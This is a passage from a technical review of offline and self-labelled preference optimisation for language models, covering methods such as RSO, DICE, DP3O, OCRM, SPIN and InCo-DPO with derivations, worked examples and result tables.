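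Coverage gets worse as the target policy moves further from the reference model. A policy that gives only the best 1% of the reference model's responses has a $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ of 100, which a large dataset might support. Developers often train policies that go much further. The average ratio $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ is never smaller than $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so for the 1.4-billion-parameter HyPO model, with a KL divergence of 27.1, it is at least 500 billion. No preference dataset covers such a policy in this sense. Since the model still improved on DPO, it must have generalised from the stored responses to others, and these guarantees do not describe that process. A measure of coverage based on shared features might describe it, but Huang and colleagues say their proof technique does not extend to one.

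Good coverage can also fail to help when the comparisons are uninformative. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the starting model had written every response, so the data represented that model as well as any dataset could. DPO still cut Llama's refusal rate by more than half, because most pairs compared two refusals.

The reply also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be circular, the natural target is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues construct two sets of preferences for which the data cover such a policy well, with probability ratios of at most 2. Yet for any method and any number of pairs, the learned policy falls short by a fixed amount on at least one of the two sets. To recognise an unbeaten policy, a learner has to know how that policy compares with other policies, and the data may not cover those.

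The most direct evidence against the reply is the shuffling experiment of Tang and colleagues. In that experiment, offline IPO did little better than usual even when trained on every response from a successful on-policy run. Tang and colleagues did not try χPO or HyPO on those responses, so a better regulariser might have closed some of the gap with on-policy training. But IPO was already the most stable of the three losses that Rafailov and colleagues compared.

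## Can a model fitted to the dataset judge the policy's new responses?

HyPO samples from the policy but has no estimate of how good the samples are. A developer can get one without buying judgements, by fitting a judge to the stored pairs and applying it to new responses. This is self-labelling, and it works as follows:

1. Fit a judge to the fixed preference pairs.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt.
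3. Use the judge to score the responses, or to pick the better one in each pair.
4. Train the policy on the result, and return to step 2 for another round if there is time.

Standard RLHF is one version of this, with the reward model as the judge, and iterative DPO is another.

The judge's labels contain no new evidence about what people prefer, but they can still help if judging is easier to learn than producing good responses.

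### RSO: sampling from an estimate of the best policy

Early DPO training used whatever responses the dataset contained. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argued that a policy meant to approximate the optimal one should learn from responses that the optimal policy would give. Their method, RSO, fits a reward model to the stored pairs, estimates the optimal policy from that model's scores, and draws responses from the estimate.

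Nobody can sample from the estimated policy directly, but a developer can sample from the starting model and throw some responses away. The derivation of DPO gives the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response as $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. Dividing by the largest such ratio removes $Z(x)$ and leaves a number between 0 and 1, which RSO uses as the probability of keeping the response:

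$$P(\text{keep } y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the starting model gives each of them equally often.

| Score | Chance of keeping it, $\beta = 1$ | Share of kept responses | Chance of keeping it, $\beta = 0.5$ | Share of kept responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 9% | 0.018 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.368 | 24% | 0.135 | 12% |
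| 2 | 1 | 67% | 1 | 87% |

The shares are the probabilities that the optimal policy for these scores would assign. As $\beta$ approaches zero, RSO keeps only the highest-scoring response, which is best-of-N selection. With a very large $\beta$, RSO keeps every response, so the scores have no effect on the sampling.

Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and kept 8, using the highest score among the remaining candidates as $r_{\max}$. They then had the judge label pairs of the kept responses and trained the policy on those pairs with DPO or a similar loss. A response that the starting model gives once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of being among the 64 candidates, so RSO rarely finds such responses.

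The main experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 policy and an 11-billion-parameter T5 judge. Given a prompt and two responses, the judge correctly picked the better one for 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs. The table compares three sources of training pairs, all with the DPO loss. Win rates are against the dataset's reference responses, with the language model PaLM 2-L as the evaluator. The human columns show how often raters picked each policy's response as the best of the three.

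| Source of the pairs | Summaries: win rate | Summaries: human choice | Dialogue: win rate | Dialogue: human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs (plain DPO) | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Starting model, labelled by the judge | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| RSO, labelled by the judge | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

RSO did best on both tasks, and raters chose its responses at least twice as often as plain DPO's. On dialogue, most of the gain in win rate came from replacing the stored responses with the starting model's own, and rejection sampling added little. The summarization results are less clear, because raters liked the policy trained on unfiltered samples least, while the automatic evaluator rated it slightly above plain DPO.

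The fitted model's judgments were only partly reliable. RSO did best on summaries with $\beta = 0.5$. It did worse with $\beta = 5$ and also with $\beta = 0$, the setting that keeps only the top-scoring responses. Using all 64 samples without rejection gave a win rate of 68.8%, no better than using 8.

The judge was also about 14 times as large as the policy, so it may have supplied knowledge from pretraining that the policy lacked. When Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, RSO's lead over DPO fell to 1 point on summaries (86.0% against 85.0%) but was still 17.5 points on dialogue (70.3% against 52.8%). T5 models are long outdated, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but sampling once from the starting model and labelling with a fitted judge is still the form of self-labelling that takes the least compute.

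### Using the policy as its own judge

A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward that can be used to judge new responses. Chen and colleagues (2024) used it in a method called DICE, described in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They generated new responses from a DPO-trained model, scored each one by the model's implicit reward, formed preference pairs from the scores and ran DPO again. They did this for two rounds. They corrected the scores for length, so that responses would not win merely by being longer, and mixed some of the original pairs into the training data.

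DICE raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by more than 8 points for both starting models, Llama-3-8B-DPO and zephyr-7B-beta. It used no preference labels beyond those from the initial DPO training and was competitive with separate reward models fitted to the same data.

These gains are large for a model that labels its own training data. A short calculation shows that some ways of self-labelling would produce no gain.

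Take any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $\Delta = h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)$ be the difference between their log ratios. The policy's own probability that $y_1$ is better is $p = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Suppose a developer draws the label at random from this probability, so that $y_1$ wins with probability $p$. If $y_1$ wins, the gradient of the DPO loss is $-\beta(1-p)\nabla\Delta$. If $y_2$ wins, it is $+\beta p\,\nabla\Delta$. The expected gradient is then

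$$p\cdot\big[-\beta(1-p)\nabla\Delta\big] + (1-p)\cdot\big[\beta p\,\nabla\Delta\big] = 0$$

In the earlier DPO example, the two implicit rewards differed by 0.5, so $p \approx 0.622$. About 62% of the labels would push the policy one way with weight 0.378, and about 38% would push it the other way with weight 0.622. Multiplying each share by its weight gives about 0.235 in both directions, so the pushes cancel.

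The cancellation happens separately for every pair, so it does not matter which responses the policy generates or how many. A single batch of labels would still move the policy a little, but only through random noise, because the policy already predicts these labels as well as possible.

The calculation assumes that the labels reflect the policy's uncertainty and that labelling and training use the same reference model to compute log ratios. Reported gains must come from violating one of these assumptions or from something other than the implicit reward.

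One alternative is to always label the response with the higher implicit reward as the winner. The pair above then always pushes the policy in the same direction, with weight 0.378, and the gap between the two rewards grows beyond 0.5. Training therefore strengthens the policy's existing rankings. Pairing the highest- and lowest-reward responses from many samples applies this push to the pairs with the largest gaps.

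A new reference model has a similar effect. If the second round of DPO measures log ratios from the policy that the first round produced, every log ratio starts again at zero, and the policy's predicted probability for every pair is 50%. Labels drawn with a probability of 62.2% then have something to teach. With ideal training, the policy $\pi_2$ after the second round is

$$\pi_2(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

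where $\pi_1$ is the policy after the first. This is also the best policy for the first round's implicit reward with $\beta$ cut in half. If the original reference model gave two responses equally often and the first round changed this to 60% and 40%, the second round would give 69% and 31%, and a third would give 77% and 23%. The ranking of responses stays the same throughout, while the penalty for moving away from the original model gets weaker.

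Sharpening of this kind can improve a policy, because a policy can rank responses well without often producing the better ones, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment on Hamiltonian cycles. But if the policy ranks worse responses higher, sharpening makes those responses more frequent.

DICE's other two components do not come from the implicit reward. The length correction adds the developer's knowledge that people do not simply want longer answers, and reusing the original pairs brings back real judgements. Chen and colleagues found both critical to the results.

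### How much depends on having a separate judge?

A controlled comparison suggests that the policy's implicit reward is a useful judge but not the best one available. Zhang and colleagues repeated their three rounds of iterative DPO, using the implicit reward instead of a separate judge to label the new responses. The average win rate was 66.8%, which closed a little over a third of the gap between the win rates of offline DPO and iterative DPO with a separate judge.

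Zhang and colleagues built the separate judge from the same fine-tuned Pythia checkpoint as the policy and trained it only on the same stored pairs. It reproduced the true preference probabilities more accurately than the implicit reward did, and was better at identifying the best and worst of up to 16 new responses.

They attribute this to the flexibility of the implicit reward. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the separate judge's final layer, which produces a single score, has about 2,000 weights, while the implicit reward's final layer, which produces token probabilities, has about 103 million. When both were trained on randomly assigned labels, the implicit reward memorised them almost perfectly, while the separate judge did no better than random guessing. The size of the final layer can't be the whole explanation, though, because both judges had the same large network underneath.

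If a separate judge is part of what makes iterative DPO work, an offline policy might benefit from it without generating anything. Zhang and colleagues' method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), uses the judge to relabel the stored pairs. For each pair, the judge estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the recorded winner really is better. The policy then trains with the loss

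$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[t\,\log p_\theta + (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\Big], \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $p_\theta$ is the policy's own preference probability for the recorded winner. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the DPO loss. With $\alpha = 0$, only the judge's estimate counts.

Suppose the judge gives the recorded winner a 70% chance of being better. With $\alpha = 0$, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target rises from 70% to 85%, and the best difference rises to 1.73. DPO would keep increasing the difference without limit. If the judge gives the recorded winner only a 20% chance, perhaps because a rater made a mistake, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a target of 60%, and the policy learns little from the pair.

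The next table compares DP3O with the other methods in the controlled experiment. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Judge | Stored responses only | New responses, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No separate judge | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% (implicit reward picks the pairs) |
| Separate judge, picks winners | not reported | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |
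| Separate judge, gives probabilities | 68.0% (DP3O) | 74.3% (iterative DP3O) |

DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Its training, including the judge, took 1.55 hours, about 42% less than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as comparable to iterative DPO, which somewhat overstates it. DP3O won 82.7% of comparisons against the starting model, within 2 points of iterative DPO, but only 53.2% against the chosen responses, about 8 points behind.

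New responses added 3.5 points without a separate judge and 6.3 points with one that supplied probabilities. Zhang and colleagues call the separate judge a key factor in the advantage of iterative training. The table supports this, but the judge accounts for only part of the advantage.

Softer labels alone do not explain DP3O's gain. Methods that assume the same chance of error for every pair did worse than plain DPO on clean data, and DP3O did worse with an implicit reward as its judge than with a separate one. A method based on the work of Fisch and colleagues, which copies the judge's scores instead of its probabilities, reached 64.6%.

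Using the judge's uncertainty helped most when the labels were noisy. When the judge is unsure about a pair, DP3O can give that pair a target close to 50%. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O had an average win rate of 59.6%, about 5 points above iterative DPO's. With 45% flipped, DP3O's win rate fell to 39.9%, still slightly above offline DPO's, while iterative DPO collapsed.

These experiments all used a small dataset of 4,700 training prompts. Zhang and colleagues also trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, again training the judge from the same starting checkpoint as the policy. DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. The DPO figures came from an earlier publication, so differences in training may explain some of these smaller gains.

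### Why the judge gets worse as the policy improves

A self-labelled response is useful only if its label is correct, and Tang and colleagues' proxy judge became less accurate as the policy moved away from the responses in the dataset.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model can be less accurate on the current policy's responses even with unlimited preference data. A reward model is usually too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Training it on the starting model's responses finds the parameters that best fit those responses, but different parameters might fit the current policy's responses better. They illustrate this with a tiny reward model that scores points on a plane. It was accurate where the starting policy chose its points, but when PPO moved the policy elsewhere, the reward model's accuracy fell, and the true reward first rose and then declined.

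Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models, with proxy reward models fitted to a gold model's labels. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula that later fitted DPO's win rates, $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. Under best-of-N selection, it followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. $a$ is the rate of improvement that a perfect judge might provide, and $b$ measures how quickly errors build up. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to its starting value at about 148. The proxy's own score can keep rising, so the developer can't rely on it to detect the decline.

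In these experiments, larger reward models improved results smoothly and predictably, but a larger policy did not make over-optimisation noticeably better or worse. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less from training, and its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

In this setup, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence either, although it did raise the proxy score. The penalty can still keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point. DICE's length correction may have similar limits. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, it changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

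### How much optimisation can a dataset support?

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clear formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are suitable answers to any given prompt. If the dataset contains $M$ comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of $K$, its average gain over the starting model is at most

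$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The data limits the gain because the $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit the prompt. The dataset contains no information about other responses, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of the suitable responses in the dataset. The best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. The KL budget imposes a limit of the same form, because a policy with a small budget can't concentrate on the best of very many draws.

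With $p = 1\%$ and 100,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed $3.9\sigma$. With a million comparisons, the limit is $4.5\sigma$, only 14% higher, and the useful KL budget grows from about 7.6 to 9.9. Beyond that budget, the comparisons provide no further useful information, and more optimisation risks exploiting the judge's errors.

The bound holds for any judge and any training method within this model, with or without label noise. But the model assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent, so a judge can't learn about one response from another, which is the main thing a real reward model does. The fraction $p$ only roughly represents generalisation. Song and colleagues' Pythia models moved much further than these budgets and still improved, so the budgets are not practical limits.

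The predicted growth matches experiments with real reward models. Aouad and colleagues fitted judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which a 70-billion-parameter gold model had labelled. Each judge picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest judge, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while one proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. A curve proportional to $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the two larger judges.

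The experiments tested only the selection and reweighting of sampled responses, without training a policy. They also used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer with a fixed dataset can't do. Even so, the slow growth suggests that learning more from each comparison may help as much as having a considerably larger dataset.

### OCRM: refitting the judge to the current policy

If the reward model is accurate on the stored responses but not on the policy's new ones, a developer can refit it. Ackermann and colleagues' method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), retrains the reward model several times during training, using the same stored pairs and no new labels. Importance weights emphasize pairs that the current policy might write, so the refitted model should be more accurate on the kind of response the policy now produces.

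In principle, the judge needs refitting after every update to the policy. Because this would take too long, OCRM runs PPO for 100,000 samples between refits. After each refit, it measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting model, since the judge should now be accurate near the current policy. It also resets the value network, which PPO uses to predict scores, because the old predictions no longer apply.

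The table adds OCRM to the earlier comparison of DPO, WPO and on-policy training, with win rates measured the same way. A two-stage run includes one refit, and a three-stage run includes two. The 6.9-billion-parameter runs used GRPO, a related reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead of PPO.

| Task and model | Ordinary on-policy training | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
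| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM with three stages beat both ordinary on-policy training and DPO in all six settings, including the three where ordinary on-policy training had done worse than DPO. Better use of the same pairs can therefore raise what on-policy training achieves, so the same-data target is not fixed. However, only the first row is an average of several runs, and Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL penalty for most of the PPO baselines.

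Much of the improvement came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from the reweighting. In a separate set of runs with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. Full OCRM reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so the new reference point accounts for nearly all of the gain at two stages and about two-thirds at three. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped but did not match OCRM.

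It is also unclear how much the weights contributed to the rest of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights to control their variance, which left them nearly equal. Their ablations do not include a reward model retrained with exactly equal weights, so part of the gain could come from retraining alone.

They also tested an alternative that refits the judge to self-labelled responses. For each prompt, they sampled ten responses from the policy, grouped them by meaning, and labelled a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. The resulting policy did worse than one trained with ordinary PPO in three of the four settings they tried, so agreement among the policy's own responses was evidently not a reliable sign of quality.

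OCRM adds little computing time to RLHF. With Pythia 1B on eight A100 GPUs, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO with the same number of generated samples. Each refit took 52 minutes, about 10 of them for computing the weights. The win rate rose more slowly with further stages, to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

Like other methods that use probability ratios, OCRM requires knowing which model wrote the stored responses. It also requires enough data to train a good judge. When Ackermann and colleagues reduced the dataset from 200,000 pairs to as few as 25,000, OCRM still outperformed PPO, but with little data both did worse than DPO and WPO.

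## Can rewriting or adding responses bring the dataset closer to the policy?

Reweighting and refitting the judge both leave the stored text as it is. A developer can also change the text, by adding responses to the dataset or by editing those already there. Such augmentation can add:

- **recombined stored responses**, with a stored response moved to a different prompt
- **text from the policy**, such as its own answer to a stored prompt or its rewording of a stored answer
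- **text or judgements from an outside model**, usually a larger one

Recombined responses and text from the policy keep to the fixed dataset, while gains from an outside model count towards the new-label target.

### Pairing a response with one written for another prompt

A judge fitted to preference pairs can learn shortcuts. If 80% of the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, a judge can get 80% of the pairs right by always picking the longer response, whatever the prompt. Bold type, emojis and stock openings can become shortcuts too. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traces this to both responses in a stored pair answering the same prompt, so the training data has no well-formatted response that is wrong only because it answers a different prompt.

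Their remedy needs no new text. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt gets its own two responses and four responses from two other prompts. Six responses make 15 pairs, which they label as follows:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the recorded verdict stands (1 pair).
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins (8 pairs).
- If neither does, the pair is a tie (6 pairs).

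In an extreme case, every chosen response has bold headings and no rejected response does, so the bold response always wins in the original dataset. In the enlarged dataset, nine of the 15 pairs compare a bold response with a plain one. The bold response wins three of these, loses two and ties four. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate falls from 100% to 56%.

Bold type is now a poor shortcut but still has some use, because a judge could fit all 15 labels by checking which response suits the prompt and picking the bold one when both do. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that the added pairs remove the influence of such features. That seems too strong, since the pairs only make the shortcut much less useful.

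The rules also assume that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which is reasonable when a language model wrote it for that prompt. In a safety dataset, though, the rejected response may be dangerous advice, and the rules would rank it above a harmless answer to a different question.

Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 pairs and a judge based on Gemma-2-9b-it. Many of the new pairs are too easy for the judge to learn from, so from a random half of them they kept only those on which the ordinary judge's probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million training examples in total. Each judge then labelled the policy's own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and they used DPO to train a policy on the best and worst of every five responses. RewardBench, in the table, is a test set of pairs for which the better response is known.

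| | Ordinary judge | Judge with recombined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate, uncorrected | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Average length of the policy's responses (characters) | 2,416 | 1,723 |

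The length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points and the uncorrected one by 2. Much of the benefit therefore came from correcting the judge's bias toward long answers. ODIN, an earlier method that corrects for length alone, reached 48.3% on the length-controlled measure and scored slightly higher than this method on MT-Bench (8.39 against 8.31). Leaving out the tie pairs lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result by less than 1 point.

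Recombination can also reduce biases other than length. In another test, Liu and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses. The judge trained with recombined pairs was less likely than the ordinary one to pick responses with that phrase. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the approach is effective. However, recombination lowered accuracy on reasoning by 4 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that style misleads judges less on mathematics and code, so there is less to correct.

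This method improves the judge but does not bring the stored text closer to the policy. Training the policy directly on recombined pairs would probably achieve little, because the rejected response would answer a different question and the policy would almost never write it. WPO's results suggest that offline training gains most from rejected responses the policy might produce.

### Self-play: a stored answer against the policy's own

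The policy's own answers can supply such rejected responses. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, do this without a judge. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on a set of good answers, and repeats two steps:

1. The current model $\pi_t$ writes its own answer $y'$ to each stored prompt.
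2. A new model learns to prefer the stored answer $y$ to $y'$.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data},\;y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, the previous round's model as the reference model, and the stored answer always marked as chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that, with ideal training, each round gives

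$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the stored answers came from. Suppose 80% of the stored answers to some kind of question are cautious and 20% are blunt, while the model gives each half the time. With $\lambda = 2$, the share of cautious answers rises to 67% after one round, 74% after two and 77% after three. It stops changing at 80%, when the model writes exactly like the data.

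SPIN therefore ultimately trains the policy to imitate its target data, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed data limits performance. In a preference dataset, the obvious responses to imitate are the chosen ones, but each is only known to be better than the response it was paired with. SPIN assumes that the chosen response is also better than the policy's own, and this assumption becomes less reliable as the policy improves. Once the policy matches the data, the assumption is right only half the time, and a policy that could do better than the chosen responses would learn to do worse.

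The method worked well below that ceiling. Chen and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using 50,000 prompts from the dialogue data already used to fine-tune it. The model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points and the second 1.3, and the gains then tapered off. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Two more passes of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data added at most about 1 point on the leaderboard. New samples also mattered, since training for longer on the first round's samples did not match the second round's results.

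After two rounds, SPIN also had a higher leaderboard average than a published model trained from the same checkpoint with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. The comparison somewhat favours SPIN, because the leaderboard mostly tests abilities that preference training hardly changes. SPIN used no preference pairs here, so the experiment does not measure how much of the on-policy advantage SPIN could recover from them. Chen and colleagues describe the target answers as human, but OpenAI's models generated the dialogues.

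### When self-play is just supervised fine-tuning

In their Theorem 2.4, Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified SPIN makes the same updates, on average, as supervised fine-tuning on the stored answers. The simplified version replaces the logarithmic loss with a linear one, $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$, leaving out terms that do not affect the gradient. It also draws $y'$ from the policy as it is at that very step. The expected gradient is

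$$g_{\text{SPIN}} = g_{\text{SFT}} + \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

where $g_{\text{SFT}}$ is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The extra term is always zero:

$$\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose a policy gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. When the common answer is the rejected sample, training lowers its relative score with weight 0.2. When the rare answer is the rejected sample, training raises the common answer's relative score with weight 0.8. Since $0.8\times0.2 = 0.2\times0.8$, rejecting everything the policy writes, regardless of quality, has no effect on average.

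The result requires no assumptions about what the model can represent, but it does not cover the following:

- **The logarithmic loss that Chen and colleagues used.** At the first step of each round, every pair has the same weight, and the expected gradient is just the supervised one multiplied by $\lambda/2$. After that, pairs that the model already separates well count for less, so the effects of the samples no longer cancel.
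- **Older samples.** SPIN draws its samples once per round and then trains on them for two passes. As soon as the policy changes, they are no longer its own. With a linear loss, the policy could then lower the loss without limit by making the old samples ever less likely, which is why Chen and colleagues rejected that loss.
- **Judged samples.** The cancellation depends on treating every sample alike. If a judge marks some samples as better than others, as in iterative DPO, training can favour the better ones.

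SPIN and supervised fine-tuning also have the same ideal endpoint, a model that writes like the data. The advantage that Chen and colleagues measured for SPIN over further fine-tuning must therefore come from differences in the training process, which could be the changing weights, the reuse of slightly old samples, or practical differences such as how soon each method overfits.

### Rewriting stored answers in the policy's own words

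The policy can also reword the stored answers, keeping their content but making them more like its own writing. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this for supervised fine-tuning in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Before training, they give the model each instruction with the stored answer as a reference, and ask for its own response. For mathematics problems, they keep the stored version if the new one reaches a different final answer.

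The next table shows results for Llama-2-7b-chat after training on OpenFunctions, a dataset for learning to call software functions. HumanEval tests programming. The last two rows measure general helpfulness and safety when a prompt includes text designed to defeat the model's safeguards.

| Test | Before training | Stored answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions (the target task) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
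| GSM8K | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
| HumanEval | 13.4 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 66.0 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Safe responses under attack | 88.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |

The model learned the task at least as well from the rewritten answers as from the originals, and it kept abilities that training on the originals had damaged. The larger the share of rewritten answers in the training data, the less the model forgot. Rewriting did not always prevent the damage completely. After training on GSM8K, the rate of safe responses under attack fell from 88.9% to 65.6% with the rewritten answers, compared with 54.8% with the originals. A newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had less to gain, but rewriting still helped it on every test Yang and colleagues ran.

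Later work refines the same idea. *Mind the Gap* (2025) rewrites the data, then uses importance weights to correct for the remaining mismatch. Rewriting first should make the weights less extreme. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) replaces the fixed rewriting prompt with a separate adapter trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both varied wording and fidelity to the original. Both methods are for supervised data, where the model learns to imitate every answer.

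### When the old label no longer fits

A preference label compares two specific texts, and rewriting one of them can remove the difference that decided the label. Suppose a user asks what year Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, and the chosen response gives 1969 while the rejected one gives 1968. When the policy rewrites the rejected response, it corrects the date and adds a helpful sentence about the crew. Training on the old label would then teach the policy to avoid a correct answer that may be the better of the two.

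This will happen more often with more capable policies, since a good model asked for its own version of a bad answer tends to improve it. Yang and colleagues' check would catch the Apollo case if the developer applied it to both responses and kept a rewritten rejected response only when its final answer was still wrong. But most preference data have no final answer to compare. People may have chosen a response for its tone, brevity or level of detail, which are the features rewriting is most likely to change.

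If a developer rewrote only the chosen responses, the rejected ones would keep another model's style, and the policy could reduce the loss by learning to tell the styles apart. Rewriting both responses and relabelling the pair with a fitted judge avoids stale labels, but this is self-labelling again and introduces the judge's errors. As a cautious compromise, the developer could keep only the rewritten pairs whose new label matches the original, although this might discard many pairs.

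### InCo-DPO: borrowing the first few words

A policy learns easily from its own text, but that text is no better than what it can already write. Answers from a stronger model are better but further from the policy. InCo-DPO (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by having an outside model write the first few tokens of a response and the policy write the rest.

The idea rests on a correlation of 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found between the scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's complete responses and the scores of their first 100 tokens. The figure is slightly inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. Given this correlation, a better opening should lead to a better answer, even when a weaker model finishes it.

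In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote an opening of 2 to 8 tokens. The policy completed five responses per prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. Wang and colleagues measured how close the text was to the policy with WPO's length-normalised weight, which is near 1 for the policy's own text. They also had the policy rewrite Qwen's complete answers. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B-it after DPO training on each kind of data.

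| Source of the responses | ArmoRM score | Closeness to the policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen alone | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen's opening, policy's continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Policy's rewriting of Qwen's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |

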